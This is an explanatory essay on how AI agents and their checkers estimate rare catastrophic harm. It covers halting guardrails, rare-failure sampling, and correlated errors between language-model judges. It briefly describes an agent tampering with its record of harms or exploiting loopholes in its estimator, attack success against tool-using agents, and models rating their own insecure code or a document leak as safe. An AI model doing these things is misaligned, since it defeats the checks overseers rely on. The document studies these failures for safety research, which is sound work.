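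The best argument for pessimism is that the posteriors may be wrong. If theory C should have had a posterior of 10%, the average would be about 9.5%, the hazard would be 4.7, and the agent should halt after all. The pessimistic estimate would not change. The average is good only if the agent weighs its theories roughly correctly, but the guarantee requires only that the true theory's prior be above a minimum. This matters most for theories about catastrophes, whose priors are often little better than guesses.

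An agent might also learn to defeat the estimate, for example by tampering with the record of harms. The theory that harm has occurred and the theory that someone has recorded harm predict the same data until the record first fails, so evidence can't distinguish them before then. With a small enough α, the guardrail considers both theories, and it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering counts as harm under the true theory. An agent might instead find loopholes in the estimator itself, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem.

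### Reducing the overcaution

Limiting false halts is another open problem. Some simple theories may wrongly predict that an action is harmful, and if the agent never tests them, they can fit any amount of data. The agent is then like the cat that avoids cold stoves. One remedy is to look for easily obtained evidence before giving up. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes that an agent should act only if the action is safe in every world that it still considers plausible. If it isn't, the agent first tries a harmless check that might rule out the worlds in which the action is dangerous. For example, an agent may remember that a folder holds temporary files, but somebody may since have put shared results there, so the agent can look up who owns the folder before deleting it.

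In a simulation with three to six possible worlds per episode, an agent that acted on the most likely world acted unsafely 41.2% of the time. Requiring safety in every plausible world reduced this to 2.5%, but the agent gave up on 52.8% of episodes. When allowed up to two checks, it never gave up, acted unsafely 2.6% of the time, and used an average of 0.55 checks per episode. The simulated checks always gave correct answers, so real ones would help less.

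When Akewar and Ranjan left the true world out of the agent's list in about 10% of episodes, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. The agent still never gave up, because the same wrong action could look right in all the remaining worlds. This is the coin problem again, and no amount of checking among the listed worlds would solve it.

An agent that stops its own reasoning could also use checks, such as asking a person or finding out whether a result is already public. But a check is useful only if it is safer than the thought, and the agent may have no such check for some thoughts.

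Bengio and colleagues suggest another remedy, a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose rewards actually lie between 0 and 1, but which starts out believing that they could fall as low as −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and potentially a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor when the value it expects from carrying on falls to −1 or below. The mentor has to know something safe to do, but doesn't have to recognise every catastrophe.

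Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the agent yields for safety, over an endless run, is at most:

*L*/(1 − γ) × ln(1/*w*)

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards and *w* is the prior of the true environment. If *L* is 100, γ is 0.9 and *w* is one in a million, the limit is about 14,000 steps. They also prove that the agent will never be the first to cause a given catastrophe if *L* is large enough. The required *L* doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the catastrophe. If that program is 100 bits long, *L* must be around 10³⁰ even before allowing for an unknown constant, and the limit on yielding grows in proportion. The agent may therefore yield for longer than anyone could wait.

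The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this would keep it from achieving anything that requires more skill than its mentors have. This could be a severe loss for an agent that reasons, because new proofs and new drugs are also unprecedented.

Withholding an answer can also do harm, which an estimate of the harm from acting leaves out. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with withholding it, so harm that would happen anyway doesn't count against the prediction. A rise from one in a million to two in a million is about the same size in log-odds as a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, which makes the guardrail sensitive to rare dangers. An agent weighing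 harm against benefit would still need the difference in probability, which is 1,000 times larger in the second case. The paper assumes that withholding is the conservative choice and says that a different analysis is needed where it isn't. Its safety theorem also measures danger by the posterior the system is trained to match, not by the truth, and leaves out harm from honest mistakes.

Some overcaution may be impossible to remove. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite text. It proves that a guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. For policies where no such algorithm exists, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The theorem gives no error rate, and the permissible outputs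 it blocks could all be ones that nobody would want.

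## Estimating rare failures of language-model agents: how errors build up

Whether an agent averages its theories or acts on the most alarming one, it needs theories that quantify the harm. The simplest way to get a number is to run an agent many times and count its failures, but this works badly when failures are rare. If an agent fails with probability *p*, there is still a 37% chance that it has not failed once after 1/*p* independent trials. It takes about 3/*p* trials to reduce that chance to 5%.

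The more harmful a failure is, the rarer it has to be before the agent is worth running, and the more trials are needed to show that it is rare enough. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car. If one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving, the maker must test-drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth releasing.

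The same problem arose with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stay on its feet. Training took just under 300,000 episodes, and the finished agent fell about once in 110,000. A tester would have needed more than 300,000 further episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

Uesato and colleagues trained a network on falls by earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, to predict which starting positions were risky. They then tested the finished agent mostly from those positions and typically found a fall within about 33 episodes. After correcting for the skewed choice of starting positions, they could estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 episodes, whereas plain sampling needed 510,000. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same ways as its earlier versions. That seems reasonable for a humanoid that falls over, but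 less so for an agent that has just acquired a new ability.

### Making failures common on purpose

A language model can fail on a question that it has already answered safely, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6%, but reached only 64%.

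Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a rare failure with fewer samples than testing the original model directly. The tester alters the model so that it fails often, samples from the altered version, and weights each failure by the original model's probability of producing that text divided by the altered model's. If the altered model is 100,000 times more likely than the original to write a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/100,000 of a failure.

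Angell and colleagues added a fixed vector to their models' internal activity. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that innocuous rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was about one in 7 million for the original wording and one in 700 for the worst of 25 paraphrases. A hazard estimate for one phrasing of a thought may therefore be a poor guide to other phrasings.

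In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model. Training rewards the copy for moving towards the event and penalises it for departing from the original model's next-word probabilities. The method automatically strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too unequal.

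Yang and colleagues wanted events whose true probabilities they could check, so most of their 319 events were simple, such as a text containing a particular rare word. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could add up those probabilities instead of waiting for the word to appear. The rarest events had probabilities of about one in a billion.

For one set of events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Plain sampling also took about 950 times as much computation, even when the method's retraining was counted. These figures are for GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, writing 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The savings in samples were generally smaller with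 the larger Gemma 2.

The method did worse on some other events. When the event was a text containing three common words in any order, which happened 0.66% of the time, the method used about 146 times as much computation as plain sampling. With three words that made the event rarer, at about four in a million, it reduced computation by only a factor of 11. When the penalty was too weak, the copy learned a few easy ways to produce the event and missed the rest, so the estimates were far too low.

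A made-up case shows why that last failure is hard to notice. Suppose a model can reach a failure by two routes, each with a probability of one in a million. The altered copy takes the first route 10% of the time but the second only once in 100 million. A tester who draws 1,000 samples will almost certainly see about 100 failures, all by the first route and all with the same small weight. The tester will then estimate the total at about one in a million, which is half the true figure, and nothing in the sample will look wrong. The second route will turn up in about one in 100,000 such tests. Its weight is 100, so the estimate will jump to about 10%, which is 50,000 times too high. The method is unbiased because these rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but someone who runs the test once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

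Long texts make unequal weights more likely, because a text's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the original model gives each of 50 tokens a probability 20% higher than the altered model does, the weight is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a tester cannot use the weights they have seen to rule out an important route they have not seen.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not alter the model. Their method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. It groups the unfinished answers by signs of where they are heading, such as the model's internal activity, then copies some from the promising groups and drops some from the crowded ones. It divides each group's share of the total probability among the answers that remain in it. They prove that the estimate is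 unbiased for any grouping, though a poor grouping makes it noisier. A tester can reuse the same samples after changing the definition of failure.

All these methods work by producing more failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during testing. This matters particularly for dangerous thoughts, because a tester can't undo them by deleting the output.

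### Forecasting from near misses

Schwarzer and Niekum instead work with a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025, which does not require any observed failures. The tester scores each input by how close the model came to failing, for example by the probability that it would reveal a secret. The highest scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The tester extends this line to forecast the worst score among a much larger number of inputs.

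The forecast can go wrong if the larger set contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test with a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion prompts from users will include about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst score was too low for all eleven models, in one of the worse cases by a factor of about 60.

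Better statistics can't fix this if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals nothing about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the models. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and trained the models to reduce the forecast's error.

In one experiment, a model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In a simulated grid with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to do the task better reduced it by a factor of 15.

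A model can also become more predictable by becoming more likely to fail. In one run without the usual safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore excludes any correction that would work by raising a risk score. With that restriction, the highest leak probability fell greatly. Since the score covered only the first token of a reply, the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found 388 leaks before training and none after.

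A near-miss score would suit an agent that halts its own reasoning, because the agent could learn from thoughts it stopped in time. Someone would have to define the score, though. The probability that a model says a password is easy to compute, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a line of thought came to producing a weapon.

### When nearly every episode is safe

An accurate record of an agent's behaviour can still mislead if the summary leaves out the size of the harm. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of an agent that does no damage in 90 episodes and 100 units of damage in each of 10 others. If the limit is 25, the agent passes on average, because its mean damage is 10. They therefore also report the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean damage in the worst episodes. For the worst tenth of episodes here, it is 100.

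In one of their tests, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding two hazards. It stayed within the cost limit of 25 in 94 of 100 episodes, but the mean cost of its worst ten episodes was 116.2. Four of those ten were within the limit, so the other six must have had a mean cost of at least 177, about seven times the limit. With only one hazard, a robot stayed within the limit in fewer episodes, 90 of 100, but the mean cost of its worst ten was only 40.9.

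Both results come from a single training run in a simulator, and the robot with two hazards achieved almost nothing at its task. They show that an agent can be safe in most episodes and still fail severely in a few, but they don't show how often this happens with language models.

A CVaR estimated from a small sample can also miss rare, catastrophic harm. Suppose one episode in 10,000 does a million units of harm and the rest do none. The true mean is 100 and the true CVaR for the worst tenth is 1,000, but a tester who runs 100 episodes will usually measure both as 0. An agent comparing benefit with hazard needs the mean, not the CVaR, but the CVaR is still useful to the designer because it shows whether a few episodes account for most of the mean.

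In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply a similar measure to language-model agents that use tools. They object that most safety systems check each step separately, although a harmless-looking step can set up a harmful one. Their system keeps a running total of the estimated harm from an agent's steps. Before each new step, it samples several possible outcomes, gives the most harmful ones the most weight, and compares the result with how much harm is still allowed under a limit for the whole task.

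In one test with Llama 3 70B, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from about 88% to 44%, and in another from 46% to 14%. But the system can respond only to outcomes that appear in its samples, and a one-in-a-million catastrophe would rarely appear there.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

A common way to estimate the probability of an event too rare to observe is to divide it into more likely steps. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) use this method to estimate how often a small language model would choose a particular unlikely token. They measure how close the model's internal state comes to producing the token, and set a series of increasing levels of closeness. At each level they estimate the chance of reaching the next one, discard the states that fall short, and make varied copies of the rest. A chance of one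 in eight is easy to measure, and ten such chances multiply to about one in a billion.

However, the method generates its varied copies at every level from a single fitted model of what internal states are normally like, so a mistake in that model could make many of the ten factors too low at once.

An agent judging a line of thought might similarly multiply the chance that the thought leads to a working attack by the chance that someone copies it, the chance that the thief can use it, and so on. One mistaken belief, for instance that attackers are incompetent, would affect several of these factors.

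How much this matters follows from a short calculation. Suppose the agent multiplies *n* factors. Its uncertainty about the natural logarithm of each has standard deviation *s*, and the errors in any two logarithms have correlation *r*. Multiplying factors means adding logarithms, so the errors add as well. The variance of their sum consists of *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*²:

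variance of the log error = *ns*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors follow bell curves on the logarithmic scale, the agent's belief about the product is lognormal, and its mean is higher than its median by a factor of e^(variance/2). With ten factors and *s* at 0.5, which means that each factor is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error in the product | Mean divided by median |
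|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 41 | 970 |
| 1 (identical errors) | Factor of 150 | 270,000 |

An agent that multiplies its median guesses for the ten factors gets the median hazard, but the halting rule uses the mean. The agent therefore underestimates the hazard by the factor in the last column. Multiplying the means instead raises the estimate by a factor of 3.5, which is enough only if the errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the estimate is still about 280 times too low. With medians, even a correlation of 0.1 increases the underestimate from a factor of 3.5 to 11.

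Here the agent is wrong about the size of a danger, and there may be only one danger. This problem is separate from cases like the tornado one, where true risk adds up over many steps even when every estimate is perfect.

The larger figures in the table are unsuitable as safety margins because they depend on possibilities that nobody can assess. At a correlation of 0.5, half of the mean comes from large errors that have only about one chance in 10,000 of occurring. With identical errors, the chance is about one in 3.5 million. A slightly different error distribution would give a very different mean. Probabilities also can't exceed 1, and for a product with a median of one in a billion, this limit alone reduces the 270,000 to about 70,000. The calculation does show that an agent's hazard estimate is very uncertain when its errors are strongly correlated, even if its estimate of each factor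 seems reasonable.

Better estimates of the factors help a great deal. Halving every error on the logarithmic scale would reduce the 970 to about 6. Checking the whole product against experience also helps, since errors in the factors must then offset one another to give the right product. But there is usually no such experience for catastrophes, which is why the agent resorted to multiplying factors.

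Wrongly assuming independence can also make an estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu compared their method with an older one that splits each internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different states as if they were independent. This turns 1,000 observed states into a million artificial ones, but it tends to overestimate the rarest events. Other methods, which searched for inputs that produced the token, often found none and estimated exactly zero.

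Under roughly equal penalties for errors in each direction, Parulekar and Liu's method beat the older one on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. They conclude that the method that overestimates may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks. An agent that will later weigh the estimate against the harm should correct the bias first, to avoid counting the harm's severity twice. The older method's errors were also more consistent across tokens, which should make them easier to correct, but only with cases whose answers are known.

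### The hazards that pass a check

An agent continues the lines of thought that look safe, and some of them look safe only because the agent has underestimated their hazards. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the general effect in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Someone who chooses the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average.

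Suppose an agent considers 1,000 lines of thought, each worth 16. The true hazard is 20 for 900 of them and 10 for the other 100. Each reading of a hazard is either 5 too high or 5 too low, with equal probability, so the readings have no bias. The agent continues a line of thought whenever its reading is below 16.

All 100 of the safer lines pass, with readings of 5 or 15. About 450 of the more dangerous lines also pass, with readings of 15. Based on these readings, the agent expects a net gain of 1,050 from the 550 lines. It actually loses 1,200, because it underestimated the hazard of every dangerous line that passed.

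The Bayesian remedy is to correct each reading with a prior before comparing it with the benefit, as with the abstaining learner. Nine in ten of the lines with a reading of 15 have a true hazard of 20, so their corrected hazard is 19 and the agent should halt them. It then continues only the 50 lines with a reading of 5, and gains 300. If the prior is right, choosing among corrected estimates causes no further disappointment on average.

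If the prior is wrong, the remedy may do nothing. If the agent wrongly believes that 900 of the lines have a hazard of 10 and only 100 have a hazard of 20, it corrects a reading of 15 to 11, continues the same 550 lines as before, and loses the same 1,200. In this example it could discover the mistake, because about 450 lines would have a reading of 25, and it expected only 50 such lines. But if only one line in a million were dangerous, it would have almost no high readings to show how common dangerous lines are.

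Selection does more damage when the agent has many options and noisy estimates. Suppose it estimates the hazards of 100 equally dangerous lines, each from ten factors as in the table, and picks the line that looks safest. If all the errors are independent, it will typically underestimate the hazard of that line by a factor of about 50. If the errors within each line have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 9,000. A mistake that affects all 100 lines equally makes every estimate wrong, but it doesn't add to the selection effect because it leaves the order of the lines unchanged.

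Uesato and colleagues faced a simple form of this problem when picking the most reliable of 50 versions of their humanoid. Under plain sampling, 36 of the 50 never fell, so a tester would have had to choose among agents with the same estimated failure rate of zero. That estimate was presumably too low for all 36. The method that concentrated on risky starting positions soon identified the weaker versions, and the version it selected was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain sampling.

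An agent can also take a second reading of the lines that pass. In the example with 1,000 lines, the first readings of the 550 that passed average about 14, while fresh readings would average about 18, the true figure. The gap would show that selection had made the first average too low. This check works only if the errors in the second reading are independent of those in the first. If the same errors recur, the second average will also be about 14.

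## Language models as judges of danger: errors shared by thinker and checker

A second opinion on a hazard helps only where its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose a thinker judges a line of thought harmless, a checker reviews that judgment, and the agent halts if either of them objects. A danger then gets through only when both miss it. The chance of this is:

P(both miss) = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + covariance

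where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates. The covariance is zero if the misses are independent, and positive if the thinker and checker tend to miss the same dangers.

Suppose the thinker and the checker each miss 1% of dangers. If their misses are unrelated, both miss one danger in 10,000. If instead all the misses fall among the hardest 2% of dangers, and each has an independent 50% chance of missing any one of those, each still misses 1% overall. But both now miss a quarter of the hard dangers, which is one in 200 of all dangers and fifty times as many as in the first case.

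When misses cluster like this, the checker catches only half of the dangers the thinker misses, instead of 99%. A checker that missed 10% of dangers independently of the thinker would do better, because both would miss only one danger in 1,000.

An agent that wrongly assumes its two checks miss dangers independently may take risks it should refuse. Suppose one line of thought in 1,000 is dangerous, and the harm is a million times the benefit *B* of an ordinary line. If the misses are independent, a line that passes both checks has an expected harm of about 0.1*B*, so the agent should continue. If the misses cluster in the hardest cases, the expected harm is about 5*B*, even though each check's own miss rate is the same, and the agent loses about 4*B* on average each time it continues.

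### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem with redundant programs. To protect an aircraft or a reactor from programming mistakes, they can have several people write the same program separately and make the system follow the majority result. People who calculated the benefit usually assumed that the versions would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work doesn't guarantee this. For each input, let θ be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². The average over all inputs is:

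P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

So the covariance in the joint-miss formula is the variance in difficulty, and the programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. In one illustration, the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. With the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it would take 17, but they had no data on the real spread.

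Adding program versions can make a majority vote worse. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a vote among more programs is more likely to be wrong on that input. An agent that halts whenever any checker objects avoids this problem, but each new checker can add false halts.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, which then ran it on a million more.

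The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given how often each program failed, there would have been only about 127 such tests if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when the computer's precision is limited. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, as did the most experienced real-time programmer in the group. The experiment tested versions of only one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that redundant versions are useless.

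One proposed explanation for why different versions of a program share errors is that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the ones that many people make. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Safety training could affect a thinker and a checker in the same way if it corrected the mistakes that only one of them makes and left the ones they share.

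### More accurate models, more similar mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are probably not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after accounting for shared developers.

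Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so part of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Whatever its cause, the agreement makes a checker less reliable if it works by solving the problem again, because a shared wrong answer will look like confirmation. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

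Accurate models agree more often simply because they are usually right, so a fair comparison has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used the measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models of the given accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. The more accurate models were more similar, and harder questions explained little of the trend. The data came from multiple-choice tests and can't show what caused the similarity.

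Similarity also affected how models graded one another. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%.

The same pattern appears in much newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies. On 400 general pairs, each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two of them erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At these error rates, a second model would repeat about three in five of the first one's errors.

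On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. The three models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. These pairs are the closest the study comes to testing judgments of danger, though choosing the better of two replies is a different task from recognising a rare catastrophe.

Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and a third of the questions came from those on which people disagreed most.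 Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

A hazard estimate is a kind of forecast, so forecasting errors are also relevant. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the outcomes could have been in the models' training data, so Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions on which all three models were right and nearly certain. Leaving these out changed the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78.

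These correlations probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome, so errors on unpredictable events are correlated even if the forecasters have nothing in common. If every event had a true chance of 50%, and two forecasters misjudged this chance independently, typically by 20 percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

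All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias, which would cause false halts if "yes" meant harm.

### When the checker is the thinker

An agent that judges its own thoughts often does so in the same conversation in which it had them, and this adds a new source of shared error. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code or use computer tools, then rate the result either in the same conversation or in a new one where the user presented it. The models rated an action as safer or more correct when they had just taken it.

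In one test of code, ratings made in a new conversation were higher for a working patch than for a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to between 89% and 92% when the ratings were made in the same conversation in which the patch was written. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code after writing it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking the documents itself.

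The bias in the model's ratings came mainly from the code appearing in the conversation as something the model had just produced. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The bias raised the ratings of bad code more than those of good code, so the checker was most lenient when the thinker had made a mistake.

A designer could easily overlook this bias, because it was often weak or absent when models rated code by other models. An agent tested on a fixed set of other agents' thoughts might therefore look much more reliable than it would be when judging its own. Moving the thought into a new conversation largely avoids the problem. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and the bias could be larger or smaller over a long project.

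A new conversation doesn't remove errors that come from the model itself. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six fairly small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model checked answers in a new context, without knowing their source, and on average the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers would therefore accept 70–90% of its own.

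Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much either. The new answer repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, 79% of the time.

The evidence that a new session improves the review of written work is weak. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. A review in a new session was better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single review there. The new-session review and the single review each found a little over a quarter of the errors. Song also discarded one run because its records were unreliable, so the comparison needs repeating.

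Checking a thought several times reduces only the misses that vary from one check to the next. Suppose a model always misses 0.5% of dangers and misses another 1% half the time, so its overall miss rate is 1%. If the agent runs ten checks and halts when any of them flags a danger, it will catch nearly all of the dangers that the model sometimes misses, but the overall miss rate cannot fall below 0.5%. If each check also wrongly flags 1% of harmless thoughts at random, the agent will halt on nearly 10% of them.

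For a more accurate model, a larger share of the remaining errors may be of the permanent kind. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which of two hint conventions each player followed. For players who had already received a hint, the results were:

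| Model | One copy wrong | Three copies all wrong | Three copies all wrong, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of it failed together more than half as often as three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, three other copies all misread the same player 78% of the time. Reasoning at 13 times the length did not make it more accurate about these players.

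Copies of an agent may share the errors in its hazard estimates, just as the guardrail in the bandit experiment shared the agent's errors. If an agent wrongly believes that a cipher is out of use, every copy will probably begin its check from the same mistake.

### When shared errors do no harm

Shared errors can make a plan more or less likely to fail, depending on the plan. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two beliefs, each right 80% of the time. A plan that fails when either belief is wrong will fail 36% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 20% of the time if the two beliefs are always wrong together. A plan that fails only when both are wrong will fail 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time with shared ones.

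If an agent halts when either the thinker or the checker objects, it misses a hazard only when both fail to object. Errors shared by the two therefore make missed hazards more common than independent errors would. They also make false halts rarer, because two mistaken objections to the same thought cause only one halt.

How much this matters depends on the harm *L* from a dangerous line. Take the earlier filter that missed one of 10 dangerous lines and made about 10,000 false halts. Adding an equally good filter with independent errors would reduce the expected number of missed dangers from 1 to 0.1 but raise the number of false halts to about 19,900. This is worthwhile only if *L* is more than about 11,000 times *B*. If *L* is below that level, a second filter with exactly the same errors would be better than an independent one, because it would change nothing.

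The accuracy an agent needs also depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Its break-even accuracy is the level above which acting is better than doing nothing. For the nonperson predicate, this level follows from the halting threshold. If a wrong action does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent must be right more than 99.9% of the time.

Beaumaster and Schrater measured the effect in a simulation where a coordinator guessed workers' hidden preferences and assigned them to tasks. A seriously wrong assignment wasted a turn in the mildest version and removed the worker for several rounds in the harshest. The break-even accuracy rose from 65.5% in the mildest version to 77.9% in the harshest. For errors that could never lead to a seriously wrong assignment, it was 26.1% in every version.

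Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the coordinator should act. Seven trained classifiers were right only 42–53% of the time, well below the break-even level for ordinary errors. Yet using them was better than doing nothing in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and harm, because fewer than 0.4% of their errors were the more harmful kind. Conversely, a checker of dangerous thoughts that is right 99.9% of the time may still be useless if the few cases it gets wrong are the catastrophic ones.

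### Making the checker's errors different

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that, for recent reasoning models, checking improved results most when the checker came from another model family, less when it came from the same family, and very little when a model checked itself. But the high correlations among GPT, Claude and Grok suggest that choosing a model from a different developer is not enough to get different errors.

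A weaker model may be a better partner for a strong judge than another strong model. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open ones. By the joint-miss formula, two frontier judges that each err 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 5% of the pairs they judge. If an open judge that errs 34% of the time replaced one of them, both judges would be wrong on about 3.6%.

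However, the open judge would also wrongly contradict the frontier judge on about 30% of pairs. This would be acceptable only if the agent could settle disagreements quickly or if false halts did little harm. Adding weak judges to a vote can make it less accurate. A mixed panel of eleven judges was right on 91.5% of the general pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

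In Hanabi, mixing models reduced shared errors slightly. When a team consisted of three different Claude models, all three misread a player 7.5% of the time, compared with 9% for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed teams were less accurate on average. Some players were hard for all the models to read, so changing the model didn't help with them.

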